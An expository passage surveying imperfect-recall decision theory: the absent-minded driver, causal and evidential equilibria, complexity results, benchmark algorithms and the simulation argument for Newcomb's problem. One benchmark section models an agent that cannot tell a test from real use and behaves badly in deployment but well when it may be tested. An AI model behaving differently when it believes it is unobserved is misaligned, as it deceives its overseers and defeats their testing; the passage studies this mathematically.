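A double halver keeps the prior probabilities of the courses of events that reach its present information set. Nothing the agent does at that set can affect whether it gets there. So when an evidential double halver compares two rules for the set, it prefers the one with the higher expected payoff at the start, given the same behaviour everywhere else.

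No change can improve a planning-optimal strategy, so no change at a single information set can. But a strategy that no single-set change can improve may still be poor, because improving it may require changes at two sets at once. The driver has only one information set, so for him the strategies that pass the evidential test are exactly the planning-optimal ones.

Tewolde and colleagues compare an agent with several information sets to a team with one player for each set, where all the players share the same payoff. The evidential equilibria are the *Nash equilibria* of the team's game, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

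### Slopes and visits

The causal test is weaker because it detects only the first-order effect of a small change. The expected payoff at the start is a polynomial in the action probabilities, because the probability of each course of events is a product of action probabilities and fixed chances. If e is the driver's probability of exiting, treated for now as a separate variable from p, his expected payoff is 4pe + p².

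The slope of this formula is 4e + 2p in p and 4p in e. At the planned strategy, where p = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both slopes are 8/3. The driver comes to an average of 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 intersections per trip, which is the *visit frequency* of his information set. Dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 8/5, the value a causal thirder puts on each action, exiting and continuing.

The same relation holds in every problem of this kind, for the reason that made the best plan pass the causal test. When the agent makes an action slightly more likely, each visit contributes the chance of reaching it times the payoff from taking the action there and following the old strategy afterwards. For continuing, the first intersection contributes 1 × 2 and the second 2/3 × 1, which add up to 8/3. For exiting, they contribute 1 × 0 and 2/3 × 4, which also add up to 8/3. A thirder's probabilities are these same chances of reaching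 each visit, divided by their total, and that total is the visit frequency. Therefore

slope in an action = visit frequency × value of that action to a causal thirder.

A causal thirder considers changing his action on only one occasion, but his calculation gives the direction in which a small change to his whole plan would help.

At a causal equilibrium, all the actions that the agent uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a higher one. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or first-order conditions, for a maximum. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the causal equilibria are exactly the strategies that meet them.

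Every maximum meets the first-order conditions, so every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. But some minima meet them too, including the poor strategy p = 7/30 on Aumann, Hart and Perry's road with three intersections.

Local reasoning is enough to find the best plan when only one strategy passes the causal test. Every problem has a best plan, and the best plan always passes, so the only strategy that passes must be the best plan. The driver with coins is an example, since only p = 2/3 passes.

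### A game that separates the three tests

Tewolde and colleagues use one small game to show that both parts of the ordering are strict. It is the game in which an evidential agent could get stuck, with a third action that did not matter there. At the first information set, the agent can choose L, C or R. If it chooses L, it comes to the same set again without knowing it. At the second information set, it chooses X or Y. The agent gets 5 if it plays L, then R, then X. It gets 1 if it plays R at once and then Y. Every other course of events pays nothing. If each letter also stands for the probability of that action, the expected payoff at the start is

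5LRX + RY.

The slopes at the first information set are 5RX for L, 0 for C, and 5LX + Y for R. At the second, they are 5LR for X and R for Y.

Suppose the agent always plays C and plans to play X. All five slopes are zero, so this is a causal equilibrium, although its payoff is 0. The agent sees no gain in playing L once, because it expects to play C next, or in playing R once, because X would follow. It has to depart from C twice to get the payoff of 5. If it moves a small probability ε from C and divides it equally between L and R, its expected payoff rises to 5(ε/2)², which is only 0.0125 when ε = 0.1. This gain is proportional to ε², so it doesn't affect the slopes.

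An evidential agent would notice the gain, but only if it considered randomising. With X fixed, always playing the same action yields 0, whether that action is L, C or R, while an equal mixture of L and R yields 1.25. An evidential agent therefore can't test a strategy by trying one action at a time, whereas a causal agent can, because its value for a mixture is an average of its values for the actions.

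As before, always playing R and then Y passes the evidential test but pays only 1, while the best plan, mixing L and R equally and then playing X, pays 5/4. Under the best plan, the slopes of L and R are both 5/2 and the visit frequency is 3/2, so a causal thirder values each action at (5/2)/(3/2) = 5/3.

| Strategy | Payoff at the start | Causal test | Evidential test | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
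| Always C, then X | 0 | Passes | Fails | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Passes | Passes | No |
| L and R equally, then X | 5/4 | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The problem disappears if a fair coin, rather than the agent, chooses between X and Y. The expected payoff becomes 2.5LR + 0.5R, and the only causal equilibrium is to play L with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.9. (The paper prints these two probabilities in reverse.) Because no other plan passes, even the weakest test is now enough to identify the best plan.

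### Forgetting without absentmindedness

Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff changes linearly with the agent's behaviour at any one information set, so the slope gives the full effect of a change there. Thirding and double halving also agree in this case, so causal and evidential agents have the same equilibria. Both kinds of agent can still fail to coordinate their choices across different information sets.

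In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, an agent moves left or right, forgets which, and moves again. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a version in which going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and one move each way pays nothing. Going right twice is best. But if the agent expects to go left on the other move, it should go left on this one too, whichever move it is making. Going left twice is therefore also an equilibrium, and would be even if going right twice paid a million. Going right with probability 1/3 on each move is another equilibrium, worth only 2/3.

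The agent can forget a chance event instead of its own move, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, the guessing problem that Halpern used and Halpern and Pass return to. The best plan is to stop if the chance outcome is left, and otherwise to continue and guess "right". This plan has an average payoff of 3.

The opposite plan, to go on after left, stop after right and guess "left", is an equilibrium worth 2.5. Always stopping, which is worth 2, can also be an equilibrium. For example, suppose the agent would guess "right" half the time if it went on. Going on would then be worth (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5 after left and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 after right, both less than the 2 for stopping. So the agent stops in both cases, and since it never has to guess, it has no reason to change how it would guess.

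Piccione and Rubinstein's notion of time consistency gives different results in these two problems because it allows the agent to change its present and later actions together. An agent that plans to go left twice would prefer to go right twice when it makes its first move, so the poor equilibrium is not time-consistent. In the guessing problem, being able to change its actions together makes the agent want to abandon the best plan after seeing left.

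Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result that explains the difference. In a problem without absentmindedness, suppose that whenever two routes to the same information set split at a chance event, the agent passes through the same information sets on both. Then a strategy is time-consistent exactly when it is planning-optimal. Roughly, the agent may forget its own moves but not what it has learned about chance.

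### Updateless policies

Taylor reached part of the ordering from the other direction in a 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, amounts to thirding here. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent repeatedly observes and acts. Each action changes the state of the world, and the final state determines the payoff. The agent's policy can depend only on its present observation, so each observation works like an information set.

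Taylor proves that every policy an updateless agent would choose is also a causal equilibrium with thirding. The proof again adds up the effects of a small change over all the visits. A commenter points out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the result. Taylor wanted a better intuition for how an updateless agent acts, and perhaps a faster way to compute its policy than comparing all policies, which is not very direct.

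Even with this result, an updateless agent can't replace planning with causal reasoning. Suppose the first exit on the driver's road is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. The best plan is always to continue. But a driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0, so he has no reason to change. Taylor compares this with a cooperative game, in which players who want the same outcome can be stuck in a poor equilibrium.

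The comments on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* extend the result to evidential agents who use double halving. Such an agent divides each course's probability among its visits, but the division cancels out, as it did for the driver. When one reader asks whether the division has any significance, the reply is that it gives evidential decision theory the beliefs about one's position that people expect it to have, but that mathematically it is "nonsense". This seems right. With one information set, the evidential calculation is the planner's calculation with an extra step that makes no difference, so the result supports evidential decision theory less than it first appears to.

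### Why anyone would build forgetful software

Most work on the absent-minded driver treats forgetting as a human weakness. Tewolde and colleagues argue that forgetting also matters for software, where it is easier to model because the designer knows exactly what the program will forget.

Privacy is one reason to make a program forget, as with Tewolde and colleagues' driving assistant. Their 2026 paper also describes a medical system that looks for blood donors. People might tell it about their health only if it deletes what it knows about anyone who turns out to be unsuitable. Similarly, an inventor who has to reveal an idea to get funding might prefer to reveal it to a program that forgets it if no deal follows.

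A program may also run as many copies, or as parts that can't communicate. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) imagine a system that recommends content on many people's phones and has to learn what they like. The phones can't communicate during the day. If each followed the same fixed rule, every user would see the same content and the system would learn very little. It does better if each phone chooses at random, for the same reason that the driver does better by flipping a coin.

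Forgetting can save computation too. Poker programs use a simplified model of the game. If the model leaves out unimportant details of earlier play, it can represent the present situation more precisely. According to the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, models of this kind were a key component of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em.

In most of these cases a designer can plan for the whole system before it runs, so the designer should almost certainly aim for the planning-optimal strategy. Equilibria are useful mainly because the best plan can be too hard to compute.

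### How hard the strategies are to find

A computer can find the best plan for a lone agent with perfect recall in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree, but no such method is known for an agent with imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a forgetful agent's expected payoff, so a general method for finding the best plan would also maximise any polynomial over the same range of probabilities.

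Even deciding whether some strategy reaches a given payoff is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. It remains NP-hard for trees only three moves deep with a single information set, and also for problems without absentmindedness. Allowing an error of a tenth of the payoff range doesn't make the problem easy.

Equilibria are easier to find, and causal equilibria are the easiest. The table gives the results for a lone agent. "Moderate accuracy" means the running time may grow with the inverse of the allowed error, and "high accuracy" means it may grow only with the number of correct digits.

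| What to find | Moderate accuracy | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Evidential equilibrium, few actions per information set | Fast method exists | As hard as the hardest problems of step-by-step improvement (PLS) |
| Causal equilibrium | Fast method exists | As hard as the hardest problems of following a smooth slope (CLS) |

Computer scientists believe that the smooth-slope problems are a strictly easier class than the step-by-step ones. A computer can find a causal equilibrium by adjusting the strategy in the direction of the slopes until it can make no more progress. It can find an evidential equilibrium by taking the information sets in turn and giving each the best rule in view of the others. The payoff rises at every step, but each step requires maximising a polynomial. If the number of actions per information set has no limit, no fast method can find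 an evidential equilibrium even to moderate accuracy, unless a widely held belief about NP-hard problems is false.

The advantage disappears if the computer has to find a *good* equilibrium. Deciding whether any causal equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard again.

How close a strategy is to an equilibrium also depends on where one measures the error. Suppose an agent reaches some information set on one run in a thousand and could gain 1 by acting differently there. Its error is 1 if measured at that set, but 0.001 if measured from the start. The 2024 paper measures from the start and argues that this suits software and teams, which should care about the overall result. A person who has reached the rare situation may reasonably prefer to measure the error there.

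Removing chance events doesn't make the problems easier either, because an absent-minded agent can produce its own randomness. Suppose an agent twice chooses heads or tails and can't tell the two occasions apart. Heads then tails leads to one continuation, tails then heads leads to another, and two matching choices give a payoff of zero. If both continuations have positive payoffs, the agent does best by choosing heads with probability 1/2, whatever those payoffs are. The two continuations are then equally likely, as they would be after a fair coin toss.

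### Several players

A lone agent always has a best plan, so it has equilibria of both kinds. When there are other players, only the causal kind is guaranteed to exist.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, add a policeman to the driver's road. The driver has committed an offence and wants to get away. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit guarantees that he catches her there. She gets 1 if she escapes and he loses 1. If she continues with probability p at each intersection and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her expected payoff is

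p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards in p, so her best reply is always to exit or continue with certainty. But if she does either, the policeman knows where to wait, and she then wants to do the other. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Since each player has only one information set, it has no evidential equilibrium either.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player controls only the present action. In one such equilibrium of this game, the driver continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. Exiting and continuing are equally good for her at any intersection, and she escapes 38 per cent of the time.

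Against this policeman, however, 0.62 is the worst value of p that she could use throughout. She would escape 45 per cent of the time by always continuing and 55 per cent by always exiting. In another causal equilibrium, she always exits and the policeman always waits at the first exit, so he catches her every time, although she would be sure to escape by continuing twice.

Lambert and colleagues find this approach appealing because it guarantees that an equilibrium exists, which lets a theorist make a prediction for every game. They accept that the approach is less suitable where players can control their later actions. The example of the driver and the policeman shows that a guaranteed equilibrium may be a poor guide to what a player should do.

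A game can lack a Nash equilibrium even without absentmindedness. In a penalty shoot-out from the 2024 paper, the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. The shooter has to randomise to be unpredictable to the goalkeeper, but two independent choices often fail to match. If the shooter could toss one coin at the start and remember the result, the game would have an equilibrium.

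Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has a Nash or evidential equilibrium is probably even harder than the NP-hard problems above. This holds even when the task is only to distinguish games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an approximate one. Finding a causal equilibrium is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game where nobody forgets. They ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. But causal equilibria are easier to find partly because fewer changes to a strategy can rule it out.

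### Test problems and algorithms

Until recently, researchers worked out decision problems with forgetful agents by hand. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of computer benchmarks for these problems. It contains 61 problems of three kinds, and the largest have more than 20 million nodes.

In the first kind, a simulator tests an agent before using it, and the agent can't tell a test from real use. In a simple example, before each of at most two tests, the simulator goes ahead with probability 4/5 and otherwise puts the agent to use. If the agent behaves badly in a test, it gets nothing. In real use it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. Let p here be the probability that it behaves well. Its expected payoff is

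(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)(10 − 9p).

Without tests, the agent would always behave badly. Here, the best plan is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.43. But always behaving badly is also a causal equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2, because an agent that passes one test expects to fail the next.

The second kind resembles the game Battleship. The agent searches a network for members of hidden groups, such as suitable patients. It remembers the members it has found but must forget everyone else it has checked, so it may check the same person again. The third kind consists of randomly generated trees, which reduce the risk that the chosen problems happen to favour one method.

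Tewolde and colleagues compared three approaches. The commercial program Gurobi searches for the best plan and, if it finishes, can guarantee that it has found it. *Gradient descent* methods look for a causal equilibrium by moving the strategy along the slopes, but someone has to choose the step size. *Regret matching*, a family of methods from game theory, also uses the slopes but needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals.

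For example, suppose the driver starts at p = 1/2 and uses RM+, the variant that resets negative totals to zero. Continuing has a slope of 3 and exiting a slope of 2, so only continuing has a positive total, and p becomes 1. At p = 1, exiting looks much better, so p falls to 0.2. The next two values are 0.656 and 0.664, already close to 2/3.

The table shows how often some of the methods matched the best payoff that any method found, and how often they converged within the time and step limits. AMSGrad is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Predictive regret matching uses the most recent slopes to predict the next ones.

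| Method | Matched the best payoff | Converged |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36% | 28% |
| Gradient descent | 44% | 72% |
| AMSGrad | 61% | 98% |
| Regret matching | 70% | 84% |
| RM+ | 70% | 90% |
| Predictive regret matching | 74% | 79% |

If anything, the comparison favoured gradient descent, because Tewolde and colleagues reported its results with the fastest of four step sizes, and AMSGrad's with the best of 27 settings. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, RM+ still took 7 minutes, while gradient descent took 45. AMSGrad converged most often, but on large search problems it tended to reach slightly worse strategies.

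Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On the reported problems it did finish, the other methods also found the best plan, usually in a small fraction of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on causal equilibria, but these were the smaller problems. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the gradient and regret-matching methods all end at an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Failures on the random trees were milder. On one with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 1.00 when its time ran out, while the other methods typically settled on strategies worth 0.92 to 0.95.

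## Whether a predictor is the same as a forgotten copy

An agent that cannot tell a test from real use faces a kind of predictor. Whoever runs the test watches what the agent does in a simulation and uses that to decide how to treat it. Tewolde and colleagues treat the simulated and real runs as one forgetful agent. If Newcomb's predictor also works by simulation, a person choosing between one box and two may be in much the same position as the absent-minded driver, and taking one box may then be the right choice under causal decision theory.

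### How strictly the driver's problem is Newcomb's

The main causal argument for taking both boxes is that doing so is better whatever the opaque box contains, so a friend who could see inside would always recommend it. This argument doesn't carry over to the driver, because neither of his acts is better in every possible situation. A friend who could see which intersection he had reached would tell him to continue at the first and exit at the second. Since the driver can't tell which one he has reached, he has to weigh the two possibilities against each other.

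*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists strict conditions for a Newcomb problem. The predictor must fill the box before the person deliberates, so that her thoughts cannot influence its contents. The driver's other toss meets this condition only if he is at the second intersection. For the problem to be interesting, evidential and causal decision theory must also disagree about what to do. With coins, an evidential double halver and a causal thirder who keeps to his plan both use p = 2/3, so they agree and the causal reasoner loses nothing. Causal reasoning can still do badly through forgetting alone, either because the driver has no coin and so no stable choice, or because a road has several equilibria and he is in a poor one.

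The correlation also has a different source. The driver's two visits belong to one information set, so he uses exactly the same p at both, and he wants the same outcome at both. But a predictor can make mistakes, and a twin can reason differently and has aims of her own. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, if an evidential reasoner's twin matches her choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r to her and defecting is worth 5 − 3r, so she should cooperate only if r is above 5/6. In Newcomb's problem, she should take one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

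David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner is a rough simulation of the other. Neal thinks it is closer to an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Suppose a participant knows that either 80 or 20 per cent of her population would take one box. The predictor has filled everyone's opaque box if the figure is 80 and nobody's if it is 20. If she thinks the two figures equally likely beforehand and sees herself as typical, her choice is 80 per cent likely to match the majority's, so evidential reasoning favours taking one box. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal concludes that she should take both boxes and that the prisoners should defect. In these cases people choose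 alike because the same things have influenced them, and none of them has any reason to wonder which person she is.

### One person in both roles

A forgetful person could act as her own predictor. Suppose a woman faces the two boxes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has forgotten Monday. She gets no money on Monday, but the organisers put $1,000,000 in Tuesday's opaque box if she takes only the opaque box on Monday, and leave it empty if she takes both. On Tuesday she keeps whatever she takes. She knows these rules but doesn't know which day it is.

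She chooses on both days whatever happens, so thirders and halfers agree that each day has a probability of 1/2. If it is Monday, taking one box gains her $1,000,000. If it is Tuesday, it costs her $1,000. A causal reasoner therefore values taking one box at

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. The margin is the same whatever she expects to do on the other day, so she doesn't need to coordinate with herself.

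According to the *simulation argument*, someone facing Newcomb's predictor is in this woman's position. To find out what she will do, the predictor runs a simulation of her, and the simulated person also seems to be standing in front of two boxes. Constructor Theory, a website that presents the argument with an automaton in place of a person, explains that neither can tell which it is, because if they could, they would know different things and the simulation would not be perfect. The person should therefore accept that she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

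The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation. The statistician Radford Neal proposed the same idea in 2006, independently according to FQxI's *Outside the Box*. Cooper and colleagues also credit Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. *Outside the Box* reports the advice as "always assume that you are the simulation", but a causal reasoner should take one box even if her chance of being the simulation is only slightly above 1 in 1,001.

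If the simulation is accurate, someone who plans in advance values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing, twice the margin a causal reasoner calculates. Neal points out that two people make the choice, the real one and the simulated one, and each contributes $499,500. The causal reasoner counts only one of these contributions as hers. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories on which a decision influences both the prediction and the physical act. In the simulation argument, she controls only one of the two.

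Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. A person then does best to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because occasionally taking both boxes in one simulation rarely changes the majority. Neal takes this result to refute the idea that the real and simulated people must make the same choice. They choose with the same probability, as the driver does on both visits, but their random draws can differ.

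With three simulations, however, a causal reasoner may still take both boxes. If she expects every copy to do so, choosing differently in one simulation would not change the majority, and choosing differently in reality would cost her $1,000. Always taking both boxes is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays $1,000 instead of about $1,000,000. So even when she may be a simulation, causal reasoning can lead her to one-box but doesn't guarantee that she will.

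### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues apply the argument to the predictor with 75 per cent accuracy. They imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. It is right half the time after heads and every time after tails, or 75 per cent of the time overall.

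The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, so the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Being the simulation corresponds to one of Beauty's two wakings after tails, so a thirder gives it probability 1/3 and a halfer gives it 1/4.

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, both agents take one box if they reason causally. The difference between them matters when that box holds more. The table shows the advantage of taking one box over taking both boxes.

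| Amount in the transparent box | Judged before the problem begins | Causal thirder | Causal halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $499,000 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $66,667 | −$50,000 |

With $400,000 in the transparent box, the best policy is still to take one box, but a causal halfer takes both. The thirder's figure for the advantage always equals the advantage judged at the start divided by 3/2, the average number of times the agent chooses, so it always has the right sign. The same relation between slopes and visits held on the road.

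### Dorothea and Theodora

Tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate can only make the prediction depend linearly on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends, using a modified twin prisoner's dilemma as a harder case.

Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, and she has to choose on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma.

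In this example, let p be the probability that Dorothea cooperates. She thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive, and will cooperate on each waking with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The probability that Theodora cooperates is 1/6 if Dorothea always defects and 5/6 if she always cooperates. Three simulations reproduce this probability exactly. On each waking, Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, does what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. Theodora wakes twice, so there are six simulated choosers and one real Dorothea. A thirder in Dorothea's position therefore assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of Theodora's simulations.

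If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is a simulation, cooperating raises the real Dorothea's payoff by 3, but only if it makes Theodora cooperate on this waking and Theodora also cooperates on the other. Her choice can affect what Theodora does on this waking only if the other two simulations split between cooperating and defecting. Three values of p are stable for a causal thirder who weighs these possibilities.

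| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The list includes the best policy, 0.88, but also the worst possible policy, 0.36. The simulation model turns the twins' problem into one about forgetting, and causal reasoning has the same weakness here as in other forgetting problems.

### Which kinds of dependence simulations can reproduce

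These simulations describe how some part of the world varies with the agent's policy, and nobody needs to run them. Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce this dependence exactly only if it is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients.

Not every polynomial can be modeled with a fixed number of simulations of the agent. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. She never cooperates if the agent always defects, so she must defect whenever every simulation defects. But if p = 1/2, she must always cooperate, which is impossible because the simulations will sometimes all defect.

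If the dependence is continuous, a series of models can approximate it as closely as desired. Each model runs more simulations than the last, computes the fraction that cooperated, and applies the dependence to that fraction. As the number of simulations grows, the models' best policies approach those of the original problem. Each model's best policies pass the causal test in that model.

In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both wakings with that same probability, so the probability on each waking is its square root. No polynomial in p equals this square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. Always cooperating is the best policy, with an expected payoff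 of 2.9, compared with 2.1 for always defecting. In the approximate models, it is also the only policy that a causal thirder finds stable once the number of simulations is large enough.

Cooper and colleagues also have a method that does without simulations. The causal test depends only on the effects of small changes in policy, so it is enough to know how quickly each dependent part of the world responds to such changes. They give each part a weight that reflects this, and set the agent's chance of being at a particular decision point in proportion to

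weight of the part that acts there × expected number of times the point occurs.

They call this *generalised generalised thirding*. It also specifies what the agent should believe she is doing if she is a part that doesn't simply copy her. It works whenever the dependence is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), and the best policy then always passes the causal test.

In the second version of the story, Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for the medicated Dorothea and 2 for Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, so her total weight is 4, and Dorothea's chance of being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, it raises by 0.2 the chance that Theodora cooperates on both wakings, which is worth 3. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

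### Where no belief about position is enough

The method fails in some cases where a predictor's response jumps as the agent's probabilities change. Suppose a machine pays an agent a large prize only if her probability of pressing Left is exactly 1/2. She also gets $1 if she actually presses Left. Her best policy is to use 1/2. A causal reasoner will stay with it only if Left and Right look equally good, so her belief that she may be the machine must count against Left by exactly $1. If the extra dollar were for Right, that belief would have to count against Right instead. Cooper and colleagues require that her belief about whether she is the machine not depend on the payoffs, so no such belief can work in both cases.

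They prove that there is a decision problem with a discontinuous dependence in which the only best policy fails the causal test under every reasonable belief. A reasonable belief must give some probability to being any exact copy of oneself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. It must also treat one's action as making the copy more likely to do the same.

The best choice can also depend on whether the agent's random draws are independent of the simulation's. In another of their examples, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If her real and simulated draws are independent, she should pick a box at random, which gains $0.50 on average. If the draws always match, any box she picks will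 be empty, so she should take neither.

But a causal reasoner cannot accept that advice. If she is the real agent, one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for it looks worthwhile. If she is the simulation and expects the real agent to take neither box, her choice makes no difference. So any chance of being the real agent is enough to make her want a box. The driver with coins avoids this problem only because his tosses are independent.

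### Whether a prediction contains anyone

The most direct objection is that a prediction need not contain anyone who could wonder where she is. A commenter on Aaronson's post raised it, arguing that the predictor only has to forecast which box someone will pick, and that perhaps only a small part of the brain matters for that. Aaronson replied that a person can base her choice on anything, such as the number of letters in the name of a childhood summer camp, so a predictor who is reliably right about the boxes must be able to predict everything else about her. He goes further and defines a person as anything that suffices to predict her future behaviour.

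This reply is stronger for a nearly perfect predictor than for an ordinary one, because most people don't choose by counting letters. The same reader added that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether someone had heard of it and accepted it.

Neal's advice depends on how the prediction works. In one of his examples, a predictor in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians achieves 80 per cent accuracy using things like church membership, library loans or bowling scores. This predictor simulates nobody, so Neal advises taking both boxes. He thinks an accuracy of 99.99 per cent would require a detailed simulation, because a choice might depend on which memory happens to surface or whether a pencil breaks. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, in which case the person choosing cannot rule out being the simulation and should take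 one box. If the simulation would instead be a "zombie" with no experience, she knows that she isn't the simulation, and Neal would advise taking both boxes, as in the town example.

Cooper and colleagues tie the argument less closely to how the predictor works. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, whether or not it is a simulation in the ordinary sense. Their approach conflicts with Neal's in the case of the Norwegians and Italians. A thirder using a coin model adjusted to 80 per cent accuracy would assign a 3/8 chance to being a simulation. That is hard to accept as a belief if she knows that the predictor only looked up her bowling scores, so Neal's position seems better here.

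An evidential reasoner would still take one box in the town, even without believing she might be simulated. Neal replies that if she learned exactly how her background was connected to the prediction, she would take both boxes whatever she had learned, so she should take both now. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. Her choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the connection, so different acts may be rational before and after. On Neal's account, the simulation argument does not support evidential decision theory, because it explains in causal terms why taking one box seems right when the predictor is almost infallible.

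No one knows whether a person could be simulated that well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, though a coarser one might be enough. A program on a digital computer is much easier to copy, and so are its surroundings if they are also digital. Neal treats copying programs as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

### Whose payoff the copy cares about

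A person who may be a simulation has a causal reason to take one box only if she cares what the real person receives. A simulation that cares only about itself, and expects to end soon after choosing, gains nothing from either choice. A person with those concerns should therefore choose as if she were real, and a causal reasoner would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference to the real person bizarre, since the simulated person has nearly the same thoughts and never knows that she is simulated.

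The reply does not carry over to twins so easily. Suppose Dorothea, in the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, thinks she is equally likely to be either twin. If she wants only what is good for Dorothea, cooperating loses 2 if she is Dorothea and gains 3 if she is Theodora, for an average gain of 0.5. But the real Theodora cares about her own sentence. If Dorothea would share that concern were she Theodora, she loses 2 by cooperating whichever twin she is. The argument works only if she would still have Dorothea's aims were she Theodora, which is true of a simulation of Dorothea but not of Theodora herself.

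### Whether the belief is justified

Cooper and colleagues are looking for beliefs that justify the best policy, not just a device for producing good choices. But generalised generalised thirding doesn't pick out a single belief, because many different weights satisfy its conditions. In the version with the medicated Dorothea, one set of weights gives her a 1/6 chance of being herself. The same paper also works through a model with one simulation for each choice, in which her chance is 1/3. Both support cooperating. If these were ordinary probabilities, she could ask which was correct, but nothing in the problem determines the answer.

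The agent may also have to ignore plain evidence about who she is. Suppose the twins wear shoes of different colours. If she gives no probability to being the twin with the other shoes, the two are not copies in the relevant sense, and by causal reasoning she should again defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow her to give some probability to being the other twin even though she can see her own shoes. The driver never has to ignore evidence in this way, because both intersections look the same to him.

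Conitzer had already shown that a plainly mistaken belief can lead to better results than a correct one, so good results alone cannot justify these beliefs. A defender could reply that an agent should locate herself by what her reasoning controls rather than by what she sees. On that view the shoes are irrelevant, but "the chance that I am Theodora" no longer means what it does for someone who has forgotten where she is. It is closer to a measure of how much a small change in the agent's policy would change Theodora's.

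That measure also depends on a prior definition of the best policy. Cooper and colleagues judge policies evidentially, by what the agent should expect if she learns that she follows them. If a predictor relied on her DNA, a causal reasoner who made her plan at any time after birth would still plan to take both boxes. She could use the method to arrive at taking only one box by choosing one act at a time, but she would need a further reason to want that result.

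## Experiments with people who cannot tell their decisions apart

Economists have also put people in the driver's position to see whether they keep to their plans. Such experiments show how people reason and which interpretation of the problem they find natural. The experiments can't settle which rule is rational, since most people might make the same mistake.

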